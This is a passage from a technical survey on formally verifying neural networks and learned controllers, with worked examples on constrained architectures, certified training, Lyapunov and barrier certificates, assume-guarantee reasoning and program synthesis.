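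The main drawback is the size of the record, which depends heavily on the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that storing it may take a lot of memory even for small networks. Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per ACAS Xu network on property 1. A tree with that many splits has about as many leaves. With some 300 multipliers at each leaf, the record would hold about 11 million numbers, or 90 megabytes in double precision, not counting lemmas. VNN-COMP does not yet require such records, though Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

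Even a perfect checker confirms only that the equations have no solution in exact real numbers. The equation o = 2·x1 can be slightly wrong when a computer runs N in single precision, so applying a checked record to the deployed network also requires a separate bound on the network's rounding errors.

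## Building and training a component so that it meets a constraint

A verifier checks a trained network. A developer who knows the specification in advance can make that check easier, or unnecessary, by restricting the network's weights, correcting its output or changing the training.

### Non-negative weights

The simplest template makes a network monotone by restricting the signs of its weights. Neither a ReLU nor a weighted sum with non-negative weights decreases when an input increases, so a network built only from these operations never lowers its output when an input rises. If the network has to be monotone in only one input, the first-layer weights of the other inputs can have any sign, but all weights in later layers must still be non-negative. To keep weights non-negative during training, the optimizer can adjust unconstrained parameters whose absolute values are used as the weights.

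N fits this template for x1 but not for x2, because x2 has weight −1 in the second unit. When x1 = 0, N equals relu(x2) + relu(−x2) = |x2|, which falls as x2 increases to 0 and then rises.

If a network is monotone in every input, it takes its largest value on a box at the corner where every input is at its upper limit, and its smallest at the opposite corner. Two runs of the network therefore give its exact range on the box, however many units it has.

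This constraint limits the functions the network can represent. A ReLU's graph only bends upwards, and adding such graphs with non-negative weights never produces a downward bend, so the output can get steeper as an input rises but cannot level off. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls this template the oldest and simplest way to get monotonicity, and says it fails to approximate many monotone functions because it lacks downward bends. A database designer would run into this limit quickly, because the number of records a search returns levels off at the size of the database.

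One remedy is to make all the weights non-positive. Each layer then reverses the direction of a change, so an even number of layers preserves it. For example, 1 − relu(1 − x) uses the weight −1 twice. It equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four layers of this kind, with ReLUs, can approximate any monotone function. It also notes that a network that can represent a function may still be hard to train, and that sign restrictions make the result depend more on the starting weights.

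Sometimes the upward bend is useful in itself. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. An input-convex network can have weights of any sign in its first layer, but the weights in later layers must be non-negative. N has this form. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a controller that uses one to score possible actions can reliably find the action with the lowest score. On a box, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner. N is 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 0 at the other two corners, so four runs prove that N ≤ 2 on the whole square. An input-convex network with the five inputs of ACAS Xu would need 32 runs, but one with 784 pixels as inputs would need 2^784. Input-convex networks also cannot represent a score that is highest in the middle of a range, such as how comfortable a room is at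 each temperature.

### Limits on the rate of change

A Lipschitz constant for a network is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. We can get one by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. ReLUs never stretch a change, so we only need to consider the weights. N's first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which stretches every change by √2 in straight-line distance. Adding the two units can stretch it by another √2. The product is 2, the constant used for N in the rounding example.

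This product is exact for N, which equals 2·x1 on the right-hand triangle, but it is often too large. For example, the network relu(x2) + relu(−x2) also has two layers that each stretch by √2, so the product is again 2. But this network computes |x2|, which never changes faster than x2 does.

A 1-Lipschitz network keeps every layer's factor at or below 1. If its highest score leads the next by m, no input change shorter than m/√2 can alter the decision, so a single run gives both the answer and its certificate. This restriction limits what ReLU networks can compute. For example, dividing both layers of the network for |x2| by √2 makes it 1-Lipschitz, but it then computes only |x2|/2. Designers avoid this loss with an activation that sorts two numbers, larger first. It turns the inputs x2/√2 and −x2/√2 into |x2|/√2 and −|x2|/√2. Subtracting the second output from the first and dividing by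 √2 gives exactly |x2|, with every layer's factor still at or below 1.

The weights need similar care, because if each layer shrinks changes slightly, a deep network will barely respond to its input. Orthogonal layers avoid this by preserving the length of changes. N's first layer becomes orthogonal when divided by √2. *Orthogonium* (2026) presents a software library of such layers, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of methods for building them. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with billions of parameters and claims the best certified results of this type on four image collections, including ImageNet. Its training is stable in a 16-bit number format, which older designs could not use reliably. But Murray's rounding-aware check certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, so getting that kind of certificate would require running the network at a higher precision.

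### Two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network computes a set of linear functions, takes the smallest value in each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. N can be written in this form as the maximum of 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 0, with one function in each group. Any continuous function with finitely many linear pieces can be written this way, so the template can express every function that a ReLU network can compute, but it may need very many groups.

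The structure makes upper bounds easy to check. The output exceeds 2.5 only if every function in at least one group exceeds 2.5, so a solver can check the bound with one linear problem per group, without considering activation patterns. Lower bounds are harder to check because the output is below a number c only if every group contains some function below c, and there are many ways to pick one function from each group.

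*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) presents a verifier that instead checks the regions of the input space separated by the boundaries where each function equals c. The number of regions has the same upper bound as for a single layer of ReLUs. For 64 functions, this bound is 2,081 with two inputs and about 8.3 million with five. The running time is polynomial in the number of units if the number of inputs is fixed, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

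Ferlez and colleagues' verifier finished more than 400 times faster than the fastest general-purpose verifier on their own test networks. VNN-COMP still uses a selection of these networks, which have two inputs and up to 64 linear functions. Ladner and colleagues explain that many tools accept only ordinary fully connected networks, so the benchmark's designer rewrote the lattice networks in that form, with most weights set to zero. The largest rewritten network has 67 million parameters. The rewriting may therefore cause much of the difficulty for general-purpose tools. The networks are randomly generated, so these results do not show how accurate a lattice network would be on a real task.

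### Correcting the output

A developer can leave the network unrestricted and correct its output in a last step. Replacing N with the smaller of N and 1.8 guarantees that the output never exceeds 1.8. This works for any weights and needs one comparison. The guarantee also holds in floating-point arithmetic, because taking the smaller of two numbers involves no rounding. Clipping changes the output on about 5% of the square's area, by at most 0.2. The alarm, which sounds above 1.5, behaves as before. Clipping at 1.4 would also satisfy the specification, but it would prevent the alarm from ever sounding.

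When a network has several outputs, the correction can move them to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints. This is called projection. Suppose a network sets the power of two motors that share a supply of 2 kilowatts, so y1 + y2 ≤ 2. If it outputs 1.5 and 1.1, the total is 0.6 too high, and the projection subtracts 0.3 from each. If the permitted set is convex and contains the right answer, projection never moves the output further from that answer, so any loss of accuracy must come from projection's effect on training.

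HardNet uses a formula for linear constraints Ay ≤ b:

y* = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ · max(0, Ay − b).

Multiplying both sides by A shows that each entry of Ay* is the smaller of the corresponding entries of Ay and b, so the correction brings every violated constraint exactly to its limit and leaves the others at their old values. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) explains that no row of A may be a linear combination of the others, so there can be no more constraints than outputs. If we also require that neither motor's power be negative, there are three constraints on two outputs, and the inverse in the formula does not exist. When A meets this condition, a network with the correction can still approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints, whereas non-negative ReLU networks cannot approximate every continuous monotone function.

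*Pinet* (2025) handles a wider range of convex sets, including the one with three constraints, by describing each set using two simpler sets that are easy to project onto. Nonlinear constraints usually need repeated corrections. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces each constraint with a linear approximation at the current output, moves the output part of the way towards satisfying that approximation, and repeats. For example, suppose two outputs must lie in a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0) and the network produces (2, 0). If each step went all the way to satisfying the approximation, the first output would go from 2 to 1.25, then 1.025, then 1.0003, getting closer to the circle but staying slightly outside. Under certain regularity conditions, the method is guaranteed to be able to make the violation smaller than any chosen tolerance. Greater accuracy requires more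 steps each time the network runs.

A common alternative is to add a penalty for violations to the training loss. This adds no computation at run time, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will meet the constraint on new inputs. A correction layer can also be part of training, although it may make learning harder. For example, wherever clipping sets the output to 1.8, small changes to the weights don't change the output, so those inputs provide no training signal. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand the speed and constraint satisfaction of such networks better than they understand how close the networks come to the best solution, especially when the layer changes the output a lot.

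### Runtime shields

Some outputs are choices from a list, so there is no nearest permitted value. A runtime shield is a small program that checks each choice and replaces a forbidden one. Property 3 for ACAS Xu rules out "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A shield could check the inputs for this situation and, when it occurs, issue the best-scoring of the other four advisories. The combined system then satisfies property 3 whatever the network outputs, and the check takes only a few comparisons. Software for language models uses the same idea when it blocks words that would break a required format.

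The replacement may be a bad choice as well. If the network's scores are wrong enough to rank "clear of conflict" first, the action ranked second may be a turn in the wrong direction. The shield also needs to act while a violation can still be avoided. A car ten metres from a wall may already be moving too fast to stop, so a shield that forbids only contact with the wall would intervene too late. Its designer needs a model of the car's braking to work out which speeds are still safe.

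A shield that checks only one input and its output cannot enforce monotonicity or robustness, because these properties relate the network's outputs on several inputs. To enforce them, the shield would have to run the network again on other inputs or use a bound such as a Lipschitz constant.

### Training against interval bounds

Certified training changes the loss, the number that training reduces, but not the architecture. An ordinary loss is low when the network gives the correct label a high score on each training image. A certified loss uses interval arithmetic to bound the scores over all images within ε of the training image, then takes the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label. If the correct label still has the highest score, the network is provably robust at that image.

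A variation on N shows why training on interval bounds makes a network easier to verify but less accurate. Let the two units be relu(x1 + b·x2) and relu(x1 − b·x2), so that b = 1 gives N. Within 0.25 of (0.5, 0.25), the true maximum is 1.5 for every b between 0 and 1, so the alarm stays silent. But interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5 + 0.5·b, because it doesn't account for the two x2 terms cancelling. A loss based on this bound pushes b towards 0. At b = 0, the bound is exact and proves the property without any splitting, but the network has become 2·relu(x1), which doesn't depend on x2. At (0.6, 1), N outputs 1.6 and the alarm sounds, while the new network outputs 1.2 and the alarm stays silent.

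Networks trained with tighter bounds usually do worse than those trained with looser ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two explanations. The first is that tighter relaxations can make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder to reduce. The second is that interval training, unlike training with other bounds, produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight.

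The most successful methods mix certified training with adversarial training, in which a search finds a damaging change to each image and the network trains on the changed image. The search may miss the worst change, so its loss can underestimate the worst-case loss, while the interval loss overestimates it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the changed image. Neither method's loss is a sound bound, but the final guarantee doesn't depend on either, because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

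Melis and colleagues trained a "teacher" network adversarially, then trained a "student" with the same architecture to match the teacher's scores and reduce the interval loss. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network classifies correctly.

| Network and radius | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
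|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Certified training made these networks' robustness provable, but it lowered standard accuracy by 9 to 20 points and did not make them more robust in practice, since the teachers resist attacks better than the students. The figure of about 0% is a rough estimate because Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images, and the verifier failed on all of them with 1,000 seconds for each.

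The weight on the interval loss controls the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, reducing the weight raised standard accuracy throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. A very high weight is therefore worse on both measures than a moderate one. Singh and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but almost useless. On CIFAR-10 it would score 10% on both measures.

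### Certified accuracy in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report the following figures for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
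| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and these used more than 800 hours of computing. An image whose check times out counts as uncertified, even if the network is robust on it. At radius 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network could be robust on up to 74.6% of the images and the other on up to 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

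Longer time limits for verification may not be worth the extra computation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared training methods by the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy that each could reach. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 did not change the set of best trade-offs. For MTL-IBP at radius 2/255, it reduced verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

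Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results in this field are too optimistic, because researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings such as the weight on the interval loss. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose the settings, every method did worse on the test set. The figures in the table may be inflated in the same way, since they come from the same group and the same training software.

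Careful tuning also changed the ranking of methods. At a radius of 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP gave the best trade-offs, with SABR better for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly better for certified accuracy. At 8/255, the differences between methods were small, and plain interval training from 2018 was still among the best when standard accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

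At a radius of 8/255, a restricted architecture reaches about five points more certified accuracy than the ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues list SortNet, a network that is 1-Lipschitz when changes are measured by their largest coordinate, with 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy. At 2/255, SortNet has 67.72% standard and 56.94% certified accuracy, well below the 83.54% and 66.04% in the table.

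Networks certified against changes measured by straight-line distance, such as LipNeXt, cannot be included in this comparison. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by 2/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.43, about three times the 0.141 at which researchers often certify such networks. High certified accuracy at 0.141 therefore does not imply high certified accuracy at 2/255.

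## Safety certificates for learned controllers and the systems around them

The specifications so far constrain one run of a network or compare two. A controller runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input, so every decision can pass its check and the sequence can still end in an accident. Suppose a cart must not go past position 1. It is at 0.9 with a speed of 0.5, each step lasts 0.1 time units, and the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 0.1 per step. Even under full braking, the cart moves to 0.95, 0.99 and then 1.02. The cart passes a position check at 0.9, but at that speed it had to start braking by 0.85 to stay within the limit.

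Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that no algorithm can compute the exact set of doomed states for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching. A verifier can instead follow sets of states forward in time. Consider a system whose state is a single number x, the distance from a target:

x' = 0.5x + 0.25·relu(x).

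Here x' is the state one step after x, and the second term is the controller's contribution. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.75 one step later. The new range is inside the old one, so x stays between −1 and 1 forever. In larger systems, the computed sets also contain states that the system cannot reach, and these extra states can accumulate with every step until the sets touch an unsafe region. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a function whose behaviour over one step determines what happens over every later step.

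### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, rather like the energy of a swinging pendulum that friction brings to rest. It must satisfy two conditions:

- V is 0 at the target and positive at every other state.
- V(x') − V(x) ≤ −κ·V(x) for some fixed κ > 0, so V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step.

For the system above, we can try the template V = p·x², with p as the blank.

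| State | Next state | V(x') | Decrease in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | 0.75x | 0.5625·p·x² | 0.4375·p·x² |
| x < 0 | 0.5x | 0.25·p·x² | 0.75·p·x² |

Any positive p works, with κ = 0.4375. After ten steps, V is at most 0.32% of its initial value. The controller slows the return to the target, since x would halve at every step without it, but the certificate only has to show that x returns.

Most systems return to the target only from some states. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, choose a box of states and certify the part of it where the Lyapunov function V is below a threshold ρ. For every state in that part, the verifier must show that V decreases and that the next state is still in the box. V therefore stays below ρ, so the system never leaves the certified part and converges to the target.

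Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box, even at states they would not certify. They certified only the region inside the largest contour of V that fits in the box. Yang, Dai and colleagues give the example of a point in a square that moves a tenth of the way to the centre at each step. If V is the squared distance to the centre, the earlier methods certify the largest disc in the square, which covers 79% of its area, while the new condition certifies the whole square.

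### Barrier functions

Safety often doesn't require reaching a target. A barrier function B only has to separate the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0.

Suppose x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and any value below −1 or above 1 is unsafe. The function B = x² − 0.64 is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. If B(x) ≤ 0, then x is between −0.8 and 0.8, so x' is between −0.4 and 0.6 and B(x') is negative. The same B works for the system x' = −x, which has no Lyapunov function because it never settles. Starting from 0.5, it jumps between 0.5 and −0.5 forever. For systems that move continuously, *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) instead requires, as the third condition, that B be decreasing wherever B = 0,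 so that motion at the boundary points inwards.

A barrier also defines the set of states that a runtime shield has to protect. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that predicts the next state before each action. If the predicted state is inside the barrier, the action goes ahead. If not, the filter switches to a backup controller for which the barrier has been proved. As long as the prediction is right, the main controller needs no proof and can be a network of any size.

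### Proposing and refuting

For most systems nobody can guess a certificate, so a learner proposes values for the template's blanks and a solver tries to refute them. Here is a system that overshoots its target:

x' = 2·relu(−x) − 0.25·relu(x).

From −1 it goes to 2, −0.5, 1 and −0.25, so it does converge, halving every two steps. With the template V = a·relu(x) + b·relu(−x), the search could run like this:

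1. The learner proposes a = 1 and b = 1. The solver returns the counterexample x = −1, where V rises from 1 to 2. Any acceptable choice therefore has b > 2a.
2. The learner proposes a = 1 and b = 5. The solver returns x = 1, where V rises from 1 to 1.25, so b must also be less than 4a.
3. The learner proposes a = 1 and b = 3. V now falls from 3 to 2 at x = −1 and from 1 to 0.75 at x = 1, and by the same proportions at all other states. The solver finds no counterexample, and the search ends.

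*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces this loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), to program synthesis from templates and sketches. The learner doesn't need to be reliable, because only the solver's final answer counts as proof.

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear-programming solver as the learner. It fits a candidate function to simulated drives of a car that a neural network steers along a path, and an SMT solver checks whether one of the function's contours is a barrier. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) trains the controller and a Lyapunov function V together by gradient descent, starting from a classical linear controller. An SMT solver searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, and the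 method adds these states to the training data.

An ordinary network verifier can serve as the solver. Yang, Hu and colleagues combine the controller, the equations of motion and two copies of the certificate into one network that takes x and outputs the certificate's values at x and x'. A counterexample to the third barrier condition is an input for which the first output is at most 0 and the second is positive. Because MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities, the query requires the second output to be at least 0 instead. This can produce a false counterexample when both outputs are exactly 0, but never a false proof.

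Yang, Hu and colleagues list several ways the loop can fail: training on new counterexamples may bring back old ones, the solver may run out of time, or the certified region may shrink to nothing. An empty region satisfies the conditions trivially because it contains no states that could violate them. Training can drift towards this useless result because a smaller region has fewer counterexamples, so researchers add a term to the loss that rewards a larger region.

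### Polynomial and neural templates

No quadratic works for the overshooting system, because p·x² quadruples when x goes from −1 to 2. Polynomials of higher degree also fail, because close to 0, any polynomial that is positive on both sides behaves like a multiple of x², x⁴ or another even power, which grows when x doubles in size and changes sign. The neural template succeeds with two units because it can be steeper on one side of the target than on the other.

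Polynomials are easier to handle. A quadratic in six variables has only 21 coefficients, and specialised solvers, known as sum-of-squares methods, find certificates for polynomial systems directly. According to Yang, Dai and colleagues, these methods have produced guarantees for linear and polynomial controllers, but not for more complex neural ones.

Yang, Dai and colleagues use both kinds of template and build the first Lyapunov condition into each. With one state variable and the target at 0, their templates are:

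- quadratic: V = (ε + r²)·x²
- neural: V = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + (ε + r²)·|x|

Here ε is a small positive constant, r is a blank that training fills in, and φ is a network with any weights. Both functions are 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever values training produces, so the solver only has to check that V decreases.

A quadratic certificate can be enough for a neural controller. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the LSNC benchmark, which concerns the stability of a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller is a small ReLU network, but the Lyapunov function is quadratic.

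### Dimensions and times

CEGIS trains on single states, but the verifier must later bound V over boxes of states, and these bounds can be loose even when no counterexample is left. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on the bounds themselves. Their method covers the region with boxes and, after each pass through the data, splits the boxes on which the bound still fails. For the drone, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. At the end of training, at least 94% of the boxes for each system needed no further splitting, and α,β-CROWN finished the rest.

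The table compares their verification times with those of Yang, Dai and colleagues, who used CEGIS. The last column shows the certified volume divided by the volume of the whole box.

| System | State variables | Time, CEGIS | Time, Shi and colleagues | Cases visited | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12 | 88% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 17,940 | 8% |
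| Drone taking off and landing | 6 | – | 16 s | 41 million | 0.9% |
| Hovering drone | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 154 million | 1.0% |
| Hovering drone, partly observed | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

In the last row, the controller does not receive the full state and has to estimate it, so the estimation errors count as extra variables. The verifier needed the boxes from training here, because when it started from the undivided region, it had not finished after 12 hours. The drones' shares are small partly because even a ball that touches every side of a six-dimensional cube fills only 8% of it. But 0.1% is still a small region, and the CEGIS controller's region was 164 times smaller.

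The cersyve benchmark, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Its certificates are ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. The next table gives the time for the final proof on six of the tasks, and the share of truly safe states that the certificate covers. Yang, Hu and colleagues estimated this share by simulation.

| Task | State variables | Equations of motion | Final proof | Safe states covered |
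|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (as in the opening example) | 2 | linear | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 5.5 s | 40% |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | nonlinear | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | 311.9 s | 87% |

The robot arm has the most variables but a much quicker proof than the pole on a cart or the robot dog, so dimension is not the only difficulty. Nonlinear motion takes longer to check because a ReLU network has to replace the equations, which adds linear regions. But the arm's certificate was the hardest to find, taking 14 minutes of further training and 15 attempts at verification.

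The robot dog example shows why it is useful to prove a certificate correct. Other researchers had used an unverified certificate as a safety filter on a real robot. Yang, Hu and colleagues found a state that this certificate classified as safe, but from which the same controller violated the safety constraint. Their verified certificate excludes that state.

### Why the number of state variables matters

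The system x' = 0.5x + 0.25·relu(x) shows where the cases come from. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic to show that V = x² decreases for x between 0.5 and 1. V(x) is at least 0.25 and V(x') is at most 0.5625, so these bounds don't prove a decrease. They suffice only if the lower end of the interval is more than three quarters of the upper end. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 takes 17 such intervals. If each of six variables needed 17 intervals, there would be 24 million boxes, and with eight variables there would be 7 billion. Tighter bounds and uneven splitting reduce these numbers, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

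A certificate has to hold throughout the region where the controller operates, whereas a robustness query for an image classifier covers only a tiny region around one picture, even though the classifier has far more inputs. Counterexamples also become harder to find as the number of variables grows, because they occupy a smaller share of the space. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method and its predecessors handle only low-dimensional systems. They suggest splitting on hidden units as well as on inputs, though they expect some systems may still have too many variables.

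The intervals also never reach 0, however many the verifier uses. Near the target, V and its decrease both approach 0, so even a small error in the bounds makes the proof fail. One solution is to check only a ring of states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to write this query, which requires V to decrease wherever c1 ≤ V(x) ≤ c2. The proof then covers the approach to the target, but states with V(x) < c1 need a separate argument.

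The 2026 version of LSNC also uses rings. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the only nonlinearities are ReLUs, with no sines or cosines.

### Errors in the model of the physical system

When a neural network replaces the equations describing a drone, a safety certificate based on that network applies to the network's approximation of the drone. Yang, Hu and colleagues point out that this does not matter for a benchmark, where the approximation can be treated as the system, but it matters for a real machine, because no equation describes its motors, loads and surroundings exactly.

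If we know how large the error can be, we can often adjust the proof. Suppose the real next state differs from 0.5x + 0.25·relu(x) by at most δ. After one step, the distance to the target at 0 is at most 0.75·|x| + δ, which is less than |x| when |x| > 4δ. So x approaches the band within 4δ of the target but may not settle at 0. The guarantee that x stays between −1 and 1 holds for any error up to 0.25.

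The hard part is justifying δ. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) learns a model from data and combines the Lyapunov conditions with error estimates based on Lipschitz constants. For example, suppose the model is within 0.001 of the real system at sample points spaced 0.01 apart, so every state is within 0.005 of a sample. If a change in input changes the output of the model and of the real system by at most 0.75 times as much, the error between samples is at most 0.001 + 2 × 0.75 × 0.005 = 0.0085, and x settles within 0.034 of the target.

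This takes 200 samples for one variable between −1 and 1, but 6.4 × 10¹³ for six such variables at the same spacing. It also depends on a limit to how fast the real system can change. Measurements at separate points cannot prove that limit, and a gust of wind or a loose bolt may violate it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) follows the same order. It identifies the system from data, then trains and verifies a controller and a Lyapunov function for it, so its guarantee also depends on how well the data describe the machine.

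A certificate for separate time steps also leaves out what happens between them. ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, accounts for this by including every state the system could pass through before the controller's next decision.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Few controllers receive the state directly. A neural network may first estimate it from camera images, and a certificate for the whole chain would need every pixel as a variable. Assume-guarantee reasoning instead divides the safety claim among the components. Each component gets a contract stating that if its inputs satisfy an assumption, its outputs satisfy a guarantee. The system is safe if every assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from a fact about the environment.

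Suppose that a sensor network estimates x and the controller uses the estimate:

- Sensor: if x is between −1 and 1, the estimate is within 0.1 of x.
- Controller and machine: if x is between −1 and 1 and the estimate is within 0.1 of it, then x' is between −1 and 1.

The second contract holds because an error of 0.1 in the estimate changes 0.25·relu(x) by at most 0.025, so the distance to the target after one step is at most 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775. The sensor is accurate only if the controller keeps x in range, and the controller does so only if the sensor is accurate. The argument is not circular, because each guarantee concerns a later moment than the assumption it depends on. If x starts in range, the first estimate is accurate, which keeps x in range for the second estimate, and so on.

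The calculation also gives the sensor's developer a target. Any error up to 1 would keep x in range, so the contract could allow ten times as much error if staying in range were the only requirement. If somebody replaces the sensor, only the sensor's contract needs to be checked again.

The sensor's contract is the weak point because no formula expresses "within 0.1 of the true distance" in terms of pixels. A developer can test the contract on recorded flights or prove a version of it for generated images, but the system's guarantee is then only as strong as that evidence. Assumptions about the environment, such as a clean lens, may have no component to guarantee them, so the machine has to monitor them while it runs.

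### The aviation case

Aircraft makers need arguments of this kind because an authority approves a product for a stated function, and the network is only one part of that product. Conventional aviation software rules require engineers to trace code to requirements, which helps expose code that does something nobody asked for, but engineers cannot trace a single network weight to a requirement in this way. Ladner and colleagues give this as a reason for formal verification when they describe the Collins Aerospace benchmark, on estimating a component's remaining life. They write that checking a network's correctness and robustness helps to demonstrate "the absence of unintended functionalities".

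Collins Aerospace and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published a joint study in 2023 on how formal methods could supply such evidence. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, which was still a draft in early 2025.

The required evidence depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses the output. The remaining-life estimate could help schedule inspections, where a mechanic may still notice a worn bearing, or it could inform pilots during a flight, when there may be no second check. Both uses depend on the network not badly overestimating the remaining life. None of the benchmark's properties establishes this, because the true remaining life is not among the network's inputs. Comparing the estimates with the true values requires data from components that engineers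 have run until they failed.

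## Replacing a learned part with a program, and writing weights from a specification

Aviation engineers can trace a requirement to a line of code but not to a weight. A developer can get around this by replacing the trained network with a program and proving things about the program. For N, an exact replacement is short:

```
if |x2| <= x1:   return 2*x1
if |x2| <= -x1:  return 0
otherwise:       return x1 + |x2|
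```

Any ReLU network can be rewritten this way, with at most one branch for each linear region. But even a small network can have billions of regions, which would make the program too long to read. Practical methods therefore produce a short program that approximates the network.

### Filling the holes in a sketch

Suppose we want simple rules for the alarm that sounds when N exceeds 1.5. The new alarm must sound whenever N > 1.5 and stay silent whenever N ≤ 1, and in between it may do either. This program sketch leaves four holes for a solver to fill:

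*sound the alarm if x1 > ?, or if x1 > ? and either x2 > ? or x2 < −?*

If each hole can hold 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 candidates, which a computer could check in seconds. Counterexamples shorten the search. At (0.5, 0), N is 1, so the alarm must be silent, which rules out the 5,000 candidates whose first hole is below 0.5. At (0.8, 0), N is 1.6, so the alarm must sound, which rules out the 2,000 candidates whose first hole is 0.8 or 0.9. Of the remaining 3,000, 755 meet the specification. The tightest has 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 in its holes. It never misses an alarm that N would give, and it adds false alarms on about 3% of the square.

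Now suppose the blanks are the weights a, b, c and d in relu(a·x1 + b·x2) + relu(c·x1 + d·x2). The first counterexample becomes the constraint relu(0.5·a) + relu(0.5·c) ≤ 1. A solver can combine this with other constraints, but there are far too many settings of the weights to try one by one. Long sketches have the same problem, since twenty blanks with ten choices each give 10^20 candidates.

### Programs that imitate a controller

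Three methods from 2018 and 2019 replace or supervise a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. A policy is a function that chooses an action for each state of a system.

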